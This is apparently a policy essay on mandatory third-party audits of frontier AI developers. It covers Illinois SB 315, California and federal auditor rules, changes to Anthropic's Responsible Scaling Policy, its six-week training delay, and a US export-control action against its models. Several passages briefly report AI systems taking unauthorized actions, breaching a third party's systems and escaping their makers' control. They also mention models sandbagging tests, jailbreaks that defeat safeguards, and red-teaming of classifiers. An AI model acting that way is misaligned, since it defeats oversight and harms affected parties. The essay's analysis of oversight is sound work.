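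One solution is to keep the secrets on the company's premises. Brundage and colleagues suggest that part of an audit team read the most sensitive material on site under a strict confidentiality agreement, and Anthropic's provision of equipment and workspace fits that approach. But evaluators then work on machines owned by the company they are evaluating. The company could in principle monitor which files they open and infer what they suspect. The evaluators may also have to leave their evidence behind. A reviewer who later wanted to check METR's judgement, as the US accounting board checks auditors' files, would then need Anthropic to have kept the records and to grant access to them.

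## Illinois's law requiring annual audits of frontier AI developers

METR works inside Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to it, but from 2028 an Illinois law will require the largest AI developers to hire an auditor every year. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) describes Illinois as the third state to impose safety and reporting duties on large AI developers, after California and New York, and the first to make them pay for outside audits.

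The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually called SB 315, borrows most of its structure. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) traces its definitions and thresholds to the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and New York's RAISE Act. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, explains that California trusts companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence because they hold much of the technical expertise. The state also gives public bodies some power to check. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required annual audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement. The law firm Cooley notes that neither California nor New York requires developers to have their compliance audited.

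### What the auditor must check

From 1 January 2028, a large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that sets out which dangers it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a threshold. The framework must cover ten subjects, including safeguards, the security of unreleased model weights, and risks from using models inside the company.

The act covers only catastrophic risks. These are risks that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

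The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with these duties, describes any material deviations and the reasons for them, and recommends improvements. The report must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have the power to carry out the framework. The lead auditor signs the report.

The act sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be. Developers must describe their thresholds but can choose them, so a company could pass the audit by promising little and keeping that promise. But the section being audited also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor who thinks a company has no good basis for calling its model safe can report that as a possible violation.

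The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. But the developer may require auditors to read sensitive material on its premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying.

The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make the auditor's fee depend on the result. But the developer chooses the auditor and can choose a different one the next year. The act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether the free tokens METR receives, or Accenture's business partnership with Anthropic, would disqualify either of them. The act does not expressly ban auditors from selling consulting to a developer they audit, or require them to wait before taking a job there.

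Nobody licenses the auditors or inspects their work, and the act fines only developers. An auditor that softens a report to keep a client risks its reputation and perhaps a lawsuit under other laws, but SB 315 adds almost nothing to the chance of getting caught or the penalty for it.

### Models below the compute threshold

SB 315's main duties apply to a developer that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The operations include later stages such as reinforcement learning, so a model that took 7 × 10^25 operations to pretrain and another 4 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning exceeds the threshold, at 1.1 × 10^26. With half as much reinforcement learning, it would total 9 × 10^25, and the act would not treat it as a frontier model.

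In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations, the act's threshold for a frontier model. Anthropic probably still counts as a large frontier developer, since "most" suggests that at least one model was above the threshold. But its duties under the act apply to frontier models as the act defines them, so it could release a Claude model below the threshold without publishing a risk summary, and the auditor would have no statutory reason to examine that model. A company whose models all stayed below the threshold would have no duties under the act, whatever its revenue. As better algorithms get more from the same computing power, increasingly capable models will fall below the threshold.

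Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* had warned that the value of SB 53, which uses the same number, would depend partly on whether California keeps its definition of "frontier" up to date. In Illinois, only the legislature can change the definition, but the state's emergency management agency, which administers the act, can recommend changes in a yearly report starting in 2029.

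The threshold is also hard for outsiders to check. Kaplan added that public estimates of the computing power behind Claude models had typically been too high, so anyone relying on them might have thought the act covered models that it does not. The agency will publish a list of the large developers that file a required annual disclosure statement, so anyone can notice if a listed company posts no audit. But a company that decides its models fall below the threshold files nothing, much like the New York employers that decided the hiring law did not apply to them. Illinois could close this gap by requiring every AI developer above a certain revenue to report its training compute to the agency confidentially.

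Some people would replace the compute test. OpenAI has urged Congress to adopt "capability-based" requirements, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). A capability test would catch an efficient but dangerous model, but someone would have to test each model to know whether the law covered it. It would be simpler to choose which companies to audit by their revenue or spending on AI, and have the auditor examine each company's most capable models, however much computing power they took.

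### Following a bad report through the law

Suppose a developer's framework promises to test whether every new model can help with biological weapons before employees use it widely. In 2028 an auditor discovers that hundreds of employees used one model for two months before anyone ran the tests. When staff ran them, the model exceeded the company's own danger threshold.

The auditor gives this report to the developer. The act does not require the auditor to warn the state, and the developer may impose confidentiality terms. The act also sets no deadline for the auditor to finish and does not stop the developer from arguing over a draft.

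The developer has 30 days after receiving the final report to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may make the redactions needed to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow. In this case it could plausibly remove the test results, because they might help someone build a weapon. The public would then learn that the company had tested late, but might not learn how dangerous the model was.

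The developer sends the same redacted version to the emergency management agency and the attorney general. Both offices may ask for access to the report, but the act again lets the company redact it. Another clause exempts "any unredacted version" that officials hold from public-records requests, so the drafters seem to have expected officials to obtain one, but the act includes no procedure for doing so. An attorney general who sued could ask the court for the full text. Employees whose job is to assess such risks could also tell the attorney general about the violation, and the act forbids the company to retaliate.

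The law does not require the developer to withdraw the model, pause training or follow the auditor's recommendations. The company could also weaken the promise it broke by changing its framework. It would have 30 days to publish the new version with a justification, and the next auditor would then check compliance with the weaker promise.

The attorney general can sue the company for a civil penalty, because failing to follow its own framework violates SB 315. Nobody else can sue under the act. If the company had tested on time but set its danger threshold recklessly high, the attorney general would have no case under the act unless the company had also misled the public.

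### Penalties and the price of an audit

The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Those amounts are 0.2% and 0.6% of annual revenue for a company that only just meets the revenue test, and 0.01% and 0.03% for a company with $10 billion in revenue. The act does not explain how to count violations, so an attorney general might argue that a company committed several in one year.

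The same limits apply to a developer that skips the audit entirely, and skipping it may be cheaper than having one. METR's November assessment of Anthropic took about two and a half full-time staff 11 weeks, or roughly 28 weeks of one person's work, to study one question. If a full compliance audit needed ten times as much work and a specialist cost $400,000 a year, the audit would cost about $2.2 million, more than twice the largest penalty for a first failure to have one. These assumptions are rough. A prominent developer would still be unlikely to skip a legally required audit openly, but for reasons other than the fine.

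Lawsuits under other laws could give developers a stronger reason to heed their auditors. SB 315 leaves those laws in force, and Cooley warns developers that an audit report could become evidence in litigation or one of the "roadmaps for regulators". A company sued after a disaster would have to explain why it had ignored its own auditor, and the damages could far exceed $3 million. The risk that a report will be used against them also gives developers a motive to hire a lenient auditor. Cooley advises clients preparing for audits to review the role of legal privilege.

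### Who could do the work

SB 315 requires an auditor to have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. The auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards". In US accounting, that phrase refers to the rules for auditing financial statements, and nobody has written an equivalent for frontier AI.

In 2024 the UK government counted 524 firms in Britain that sell checks on AI, 84 of which specialised in the work. But their clients are mostly businesses that use ordinary AI products. The UK technology department's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* lists quality, skills and access to information among the market's main problems.

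Non-profits such as METR understand frontier models best, but they are small, and most of their experience is in research and testing. Developers often hire outsiders for reasons that have little to do with auditing, and the Frontier Model Forum describes assessments meant to design a specialised test or add staff during a busy period. An organisation that designed a developer's test for weapons risks should not later audit it, so some of the best-qualified candidates may have conflicts of interest.

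Accounting and consulting firms, by contrast, have thousands of people who can sample records, test whether a control works and defend a signed opinion, but few who could tell whether a model had deliberately underperformed on a test. Because the act lets auditors contract for technical expertise, the most practical arrangement for 2028 is probably an accounting firm working with a specialist organisation. Each should sign its own part so that readers know who vouched for what.

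If each audit took about five person-years, as in the rough estimate above, auditing six developers a year would take about 30 full-time people. An accounting firm could easily spare that many auditors, but it would be harder to find enough people who understand frontier models and do not work for a company that builds them. Such people can also change jobs quickly. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one writer has joined Anthropic, another has joined California's emergency services office, and an outside adviser has joined OpenAI.

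A legal requirement may increase the supply of auditors by giving firms a reason to train them. *Going pro* (2025), an Ada Lovelace Institute report on turning AI assurance into a profession, observes that regulation, including New York City's hiring law, has created some of the existing demand. It also notes that the federal government has been reviewing and rescinding rules it thinks might hold back American companies. A firm deciding in 2026 whether to train frontier auditors has to consider whether the Illinois requirement will survive until 2028.

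### California, Virginia and Congress

California has started by regulating auditors but does not require frontier developers to hire them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on 9 September 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the first, which gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 2028 to set criteria for independent verification organizations (IVOs). The agency will designate auditors that have shown expertise in assessing AI risks, and must write procedures for suspending those that misrepresent their work, have conflicts of interest or let their cybersecurity lapse. An IVO may charge the company it assesses market rates, provided the fee does not depend on the result.

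The second law makes registration compulsory for anyone who sells audits of compliance with California law. From 2029, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the public will be able to report misconduct by a registered auditor, and the agency will be able to investigate, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case for prosecution. Licensed accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from some of the rules, and the state accountancy board would investigate complaints against them.

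Virginia has only ordered a study. The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026) directed the commission to consider whether measurable indicators of AI risk exist, what a system of IVOs would cost, and whether the state could license them. The commission's report was due by 1 November 2026.

Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in Congress on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its referral to two House committees. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), an under secretary would license IVOs, and each "very large" developer would have to retain one for continuing assessment. The IVO would judge whether the company's framework, governance and safeguards reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, which SB 315 does not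 require its auditors to do. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day.

According to PolicyRisk's *HR 9925*, the bill would count a developer as very large if, over the previous 36 months, it had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Those tests would identify the biggest companies more reliably than compute does. But the bill keeps the 10^26 compute threshold in its definition of a frontier model (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026), so efficient models could fall outside the bill too.

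| Measure | Status | Must developers have an audit? | Who approves the auditors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law; audits start in 2028 | Yes, every year, if large | Nobody |
| California SB 813 | Law; criteria due by 2028 | No | A state agency, for auditors that want IVO status |
| California AB 1405 | Law; register due by 2029 | No | The same agency, through compulsory registration |
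| Virginia HB 797 | Law; study due November 2026 | No | The study was to consider licensing |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Bill introduced in July 2026 | Yes, continuously, if very large | A federal under secretary, by licence |

An earlier federal draft would have required IVOs to audit developers twice a year and whenever the director of the government's AI standards centre asked, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported industry complaints about its "aggressive auditing regime". But in September, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, endorsed the FRONTIER Act's requirement for outside assessments. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026) identifies this as the company's first support for such a federal mandate.

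### The case for compulsory audits

Brundage and colleagues argue that lasting adoption of AI needs justified trust, which companies cannot create by vouching for themselves. That argument alone would support voluntary audits, but experience with voluntary audits supports making them compulsory. Anthropic could drop METR's planned check on computing power halfway through, and any of the four companies in METR's pilot could have left without the public finding out. Under SB 315, a developer that refused to give its auditor necessary material would be breaking the law, and a company on the state's list could not quietly stop having audits. The ban on misleading statements also becomes easier to enforce, because an outsider has compared the public version with the private one.

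Those gains depend on what auditors examine. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* likens an auditor who checks only compliance to a detective who checks only that a suspect's alibi is consistent. It recommends that assessors also repeat the developer's tests of what a model can do and attack its safeguards. An Illinois auditor could do some of this when assessing internal controls, but one who wanted to save money could probably review only the paperwork.

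King, in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, prefers to have independent verification organizations judge whether a framework would be adequate if the company followed it, which avoids writing technical standards into a law that will soon be out of date. This would answer the complaint about checklists, but a private firm would then decide how much catastrophic risk is acceptable, and there is no settled way to measure that risk. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that safety audits work best against a defined set of expectations. Until those exist, auditors should give separate opinions on whether the company kept its rules and whether the rules are good enough, so that readers could put more trust in the opinion on compliance.

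The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that outside assessments can miss the most consequential sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect companies more than the public. SB 315 does fairly well on the first problem because it covers models used only inside the company if they exceed the compute threshold. It leaves out nearly all everyday harms, such as discrimination and most fraud. This makes the audits more manageable, but a clean report covers very little of what most users encounter.

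A second Illinois bill, the General Assembly's proposed *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444, 2026), would shield a developer from liability for critical harms if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report, unless it had caused the harms intentionally or recklessly. If a clean audit gave the same protection, developers would value the least demanding auditors most. SB 315 avoids this problem by leaving every other legal duty in place. California's SB 813 makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. This rule is sensible because a careful company can present its audit to a jury, and the other side can show that the auditor was careless.

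The companies' support for these laws makes some people suspicious. The Daily Herald reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic backed SB 315, and OpenAI also supported both California laws. A requirement with small fines and an auditor the company chooses is a light burden for them. But the $500 million revenue test exempts small competitors, so SB 315 is a poor tool for keeping them out of the market.

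The provisions cut from the California bills are more worrying than who supported the bills. Early versions of AB 1405 barred auditors from taking a job with an audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting one only while they are taking part in the audit. An analysis of the California State Assembly's *SB 813* describes a state commission that the bill once included. BSA, a software industry group, welcomed the August amendments that removed the commission and the state's task of developing minimum standards. The working groups that will now help identify standards must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know the technology, but the agency needs enough expertise of its own to overrule them.

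BSA still opposed SB 813 as premature, because national and international standards are unfinished and each state might develop its own. The concern about duplication is fair, since three states already regulate frontier developers. SB 315 partly addresses it by letting a developer comply with a federal law instead, if the Illinois agency finds that the law requires audits at least as strict and has equivalent rules on incidents and catastrophic risk. SB 315 also stops Illinois cities from making their own rules for frontier models.

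OpenAI would prefer a federal requirement. A single federal audit with daily fines and licensed auditors would be stronger than the Illinois one and cheaper than several state audits. But a federal law could also override the state's rules and require weaker audits, or none. If it passed before 2028, the Illinois audits might never begin.

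## Limits that AI companies set for themselves: Anthropic's safety policy

From 2028, auditors in Illinois will check whether AI developers follow safety frameworks they wrote themselves. Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon adopted similar ones. Developers can also revise their own frameworks. The eighth revision of Anthropic's policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July 2026.

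### From a danger to a safeguard

A safety framework is meant to work as a set of if-then rules. The company names a danger, decides which abilities in a model would make that danger serious, and tests new models for them. If a model has those abilities, the company must put specified safeguards in place before going further. Under the strictest rules, it must halt until the safeguards are ready.

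Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) sets one threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. In 2025 Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 by asking people to plan how they would acquire a biological weapon. Plans by those who used the model scored about two and a half times as high as plans by those who had only the internet. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model had reached the threshold, so that May it switched on a stricter set of safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3.

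The most important of these are classifiers, which are separate AI models that screen what users ask and what Claude writes and block material that could help with such weapons. Trusted users, such as some biologists, can get exemptions. Anthropic also pays outsiders to report weaknesses, has its own staff attack the classifiers, watches for attempts at misuse, and guards the model's weights against theft.

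Anthropic tests the filters by attacking them. In early 2025 it published results from testing a prototype against 10,000 computer-generated attempts to extract forbidden answers. The prototype cut the share of attempts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. It also increased the computing power needed to run the model by about 24% and caused slightly more refusals of harmless requests.

Anthropic says that a developer should make a "strong argument" that its model will not make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm, whether they use the product or steal the weights. No particular score counts as a pass. The company's experts draft the argument and other employees criticise it. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, who oversees the policy, then decide whether it is good enough. The board of directors hears about the decision afterwards.

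Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a risk report only when the report covers a model that could dramatically speed up research and the public version leaves out information that readers would need to judge the risk. An outside firm also checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether its safety judgements were right. An employee who thinks a judgement was wrong can report it anonymously, and at least one of the executives who receive such reports does not work under the responsible scaling officer. Boeing's delegates had less protection, though both companies make the final decision themselves.

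### The promise to pause

The first version of the policy included a much more demanding safeguard. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The board approved the policy, and had to approve any changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group with no financial stake in Anthropic that elects some of its directors. Anthropic later summarised the promise as a "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". From the start, however, Anthropic reserved the right to lower its requirements if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without similar protections.

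Anthropic's safety policy had its first serious test in May 2025, and the company largely passed. Its chief executive and responsible scaling officer turned on costly safeguards without waiting for proof that they were necessary. But eight days earlier, the company had narrowed the accompanying security standard so that it no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing the model's weights. Perhaps no AI company can stop a skilled employee who already works with the weights, but Anthropic made the change just before it would have had to meet the standard.

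Anthropic removed the commitment to pause from its safety policy on 24 February 2026. The new version separates the safeguards Anthropic plans to adopt whatever its competitors do from stronger ones that it recommends to the whole industry. The company wrote of the stronger safeguards that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them in consultation with Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

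Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a model that could double the pace of AI progress, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety, and Anthropic's own protections are worse. Both conditions are hard to meet. Anthropic can end the first delay once it no longer believes it has a significant lead, and it concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit, but this added no commitment to do so.

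In the February policy, Anthropic wrote that no developer had yet had to pause alone while less careful ones continued. Anthropic therefore withdrew its promise before the promise had required it to pause.

### The case for flexibility, and what competitors allow themselves

Anthropic mainly argues that the danger depends on what all developers do. If the careful ones stop, it says, they will lose the ability to do safety research on the best models, and developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. According to Semafor, an executive told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

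Anthropic (2026) adds that the thresholds turned out to be far vaguer than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that it was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to settle the question, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time the trial ended. The company also doubted that it could meet the highest safety levels alone, citing a judgement by RAND, a US research institute, that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". It could have defined those levels so that they were easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose. Anthropic deserves some credit for admitting the problem rather than quietly lowering the standard.

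In a comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), RogerDearnaley puts numbers on the argument about competitors. A company might believe that advanced AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if it builds the AI itself, but only a 60% chance if a competitor does. By that estimate, stopping alone would cut the chance of a good outcome by 20 percentage points. The calculation assumes that the company is safer than its competitors and that they would not slow down if it stopped. Competitors that also considered themselves safer would reach the same conclusion, so no company would stop.

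Other developers have written similar exceptions into their frameworks. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework lets the company relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones, but it set no conditions like OpenAI's.

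OpenAI's rule is easier for outsiders to check, because it depends on a specific event and requires an announcement. Anthropic's current policy has a stronger internal check, because the board and the trust must explicitly approve the risk report if the argument that competitors pose the same danger anyway is a major reason for going ahead. But under any of these rules, one careless company can give the others a reason to lower their standards.

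Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that good practice spreads too. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says those companies then take much more interest in that practice. If Anthropic's example influences other companies that much, they must also be influenced when it abandons a promise. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, asks, "If Anthropic can't make the commitment, why should anyone else?"

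### The threshold for AI-accelerated progress

In November 2026 Anthropic reported that it had met one of its most serious thresholds. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes two ways to meet it. One is to build a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is to "observe or expect" AI capabilities improving at double the normal pace, with automated research plausibly causing a substantial part of the increase.

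Anthropic disclosed the decision on 10 November in an amendment to its share sale prospectus. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and on "what we expect from future models", not on what it had seen from current ones. A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

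It makes sense to let expectations count, because by the time test scores show faster progress, the research behind it is over. Anthropic admitted to investors that it had noticed an earlier acceleration only after it happened. But outsiders cannot examine the company's expectation. Anthropic had redacted its forecasts from METR's November assessment, and the filing did not say which models the company had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when.

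Meeting the threshold did not require Anthropic to stop anything. Anthropic plans to attempt ambitious security research, keep and analyse central records of all critical development work, test Claude's behaviour more systematically, and publish its findings with outside review. Under the policy in force in 2025, a model that doubled the pace of progress would have needed at least enough security to resist theft by state hackers. Anthropic moved that level of security into its recommendations for the industry in the 2026 policy.

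### Six weeks' delay

Anthropic had already paused some work in the summer because of incidents rather than thresholds. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company suspended outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and stopped its riskier reinforcement-learning exercises for several weeks. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI also paused training because its own agents had breached Hugging Face.

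In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) called on the industry to slow down so that safety work could keep up. But in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interpreted Anthropic's October prospectus as saying that the company would admit embedded evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the whole industry did.

On 30 November it went somewhat further. Along with proposals for legislation, Amodei announced three measures:

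- Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, notes that the company may extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January.
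- It paused general release of new frontier models so that safety and security could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported.
- As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model for research to make future models more capable.

Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the six-week training delay, and called it very substantial in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Its effect on dangerous capabilities looks much smaller, because the company delayed one training run while the rest of its research continued. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated that the delay would postpone those capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace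 the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks this estimate is slightly too low, but even four days would be less than a tenth of the six weeks.

The 14-day wait may matter more because it applies again to each new model. If Anthropic kept the wait in place throughout a period of rapid automation, the group estimates that AI would take over AI research about two weeks later and nearly all office work about four weeks later. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same forecasting model and found that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Häggström (2026), a scathing critic of the 14-day wait, supposes in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that very dangerous AI is six generations of models away, in which case six full waits would add up to 84 days. The forecast delay is shorter because researchers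 can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped that pacing would gain an extra year or two.

These figures all depend on forecasts of something that has never happened. Both groups used the same model, so their agreement is weak confirmation. The figures also measure only how long the delay postpones dangerous capabilities. One of the delay's main purposes was to give Anthropic's security engineers time to protect the next model's weights before training starts, and they get the full six weeks for that.

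The staff transfers may be a bigger sacrifice for Anthropic than the delay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security indefinitely and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. The shares rose about 7% when trading opened, but rumours of a code-breaking breakthrough had also been circulating, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors viewed the delay.

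Outsiders cannot easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining a set of models and would have spent those weeks on later training stages anyway. The embedded METR team could check this if Anthropic showed the team how it used its chips before and during the delay, but Anthropic had dropped a similar check in the autumn. After the summer's pauses, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards non-profit, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

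### The critics

On 18 November, shortly before the delay became public, the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers accused the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment in February. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week, including those of safety researchers and supporters of faster AI development.

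Some of Anthropic's staff had reached similar conclusions. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Coxon later spoke to more than 100 protesters outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters on the day its shares began trading. A resignation shows that someone with inside knowledge was worried enough to give up a good job, but it doesn't give outsiders the evidence behind the worry, and colleagues with the same information stayed. Anthropic does at least promise not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop former employees from raising safety concerns.

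The critics disagree about what Anthropic should do. Lifland welcomes the waiting period but wants it longer, and would prefer the US to pause AI research as soon as possible while negotiating a slowdown with China. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's strategy of leading by example also draws competitors into a faster race towards superintelligence.

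The critics have the better case on the narrower question of whether a company will keep a burdensome promise to itself. Anthropic kept its rules in 2025, when the burden was reasonable, but removed its commitment to pause once it expected later safeguards to be too hard to achieve alone. The November delay shows that its executives will still make some sacrifice for safety, but they chose the length themselves and will decide in January whether it was enough. The board and the trust could restrain them, though Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as giving the founders a special class of shares and letting them, together with employees, overrule the trust.

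## The US government's checks on AI models before release

In June 2026, the US government made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models within hours. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an order that invited developers to submit models for review and said it did not create a licensing requirement. When Anthropic delayed training that November, it chose the length of the delay itself.

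### From an invitation to an order

Officials had been worried since April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was strikingly good at hacking into computer systems. Trump responded on 2 June by signing Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The developer of a covered model may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The order states that none of this authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

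The test covers only hacking. A model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, but was no better at breaking into computers than its predecessors, would not qualify under the order's wording.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that on 12 June Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department telling it to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, wherever they were. The two products share one underlying model, but Mythos lacks some of the safeguards that Fable has for public use. Anthropic could not reliably tell its users' nationality, so it switched both products off for everybody.

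The government's reason was a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said that a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated one serious enough to make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow and exposed only a handful of minor vulnerabilities. It said the government had known about these before Fable's release and that other public models shared them. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which has invested heavily in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon plausibly did find a flaw, since an investor stands to lose money by exaggerating one. But the government published no evidence, so it is hard to say how dangerous the flaw was.

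On 26 June the department let some "trusted" US organisations use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it withdrew the controls. Anthropic began restoring access the next day. According to Reuters' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

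OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone, but on 26 June, at the government's request, it offered the model only to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to officials. RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm, quotes OpenAI as saying that it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default". The public got the model on 9 July (Coleman 2026, *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)*), weeks before the government had finished writing the framework that the June order called for.

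In September, after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, Trump asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. Two months later the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The December accord, in which six companies promised to bring in outside auditors, is more specific. But the companies will hire the auditors themselves. Enron had the same arrangement with Arthur Andersen, which gave the auditor a reason to go easy on it.

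### How export law reached a model already on sale

US export law deals mostly with goods, but it also covers technology sent electronically or shared in conversation. The Commerce Department's action against Anthropic depended on four steps.

1. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the regulations under it let the department require a licence for exports that could threaten national security, including exports of intangible technology.
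2. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The rule treats people as foreign unless they are citizens or lawful permanent residents.
3. The department can send a single company an "is informed" letter, which tells it that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The requirement takes effect at once. The department need not consult the public first, and does not publish the letter.
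4. Without a licence, Anthropic had to turn away every foreign user. Since it could not pick them out, it had to turn away everyone.

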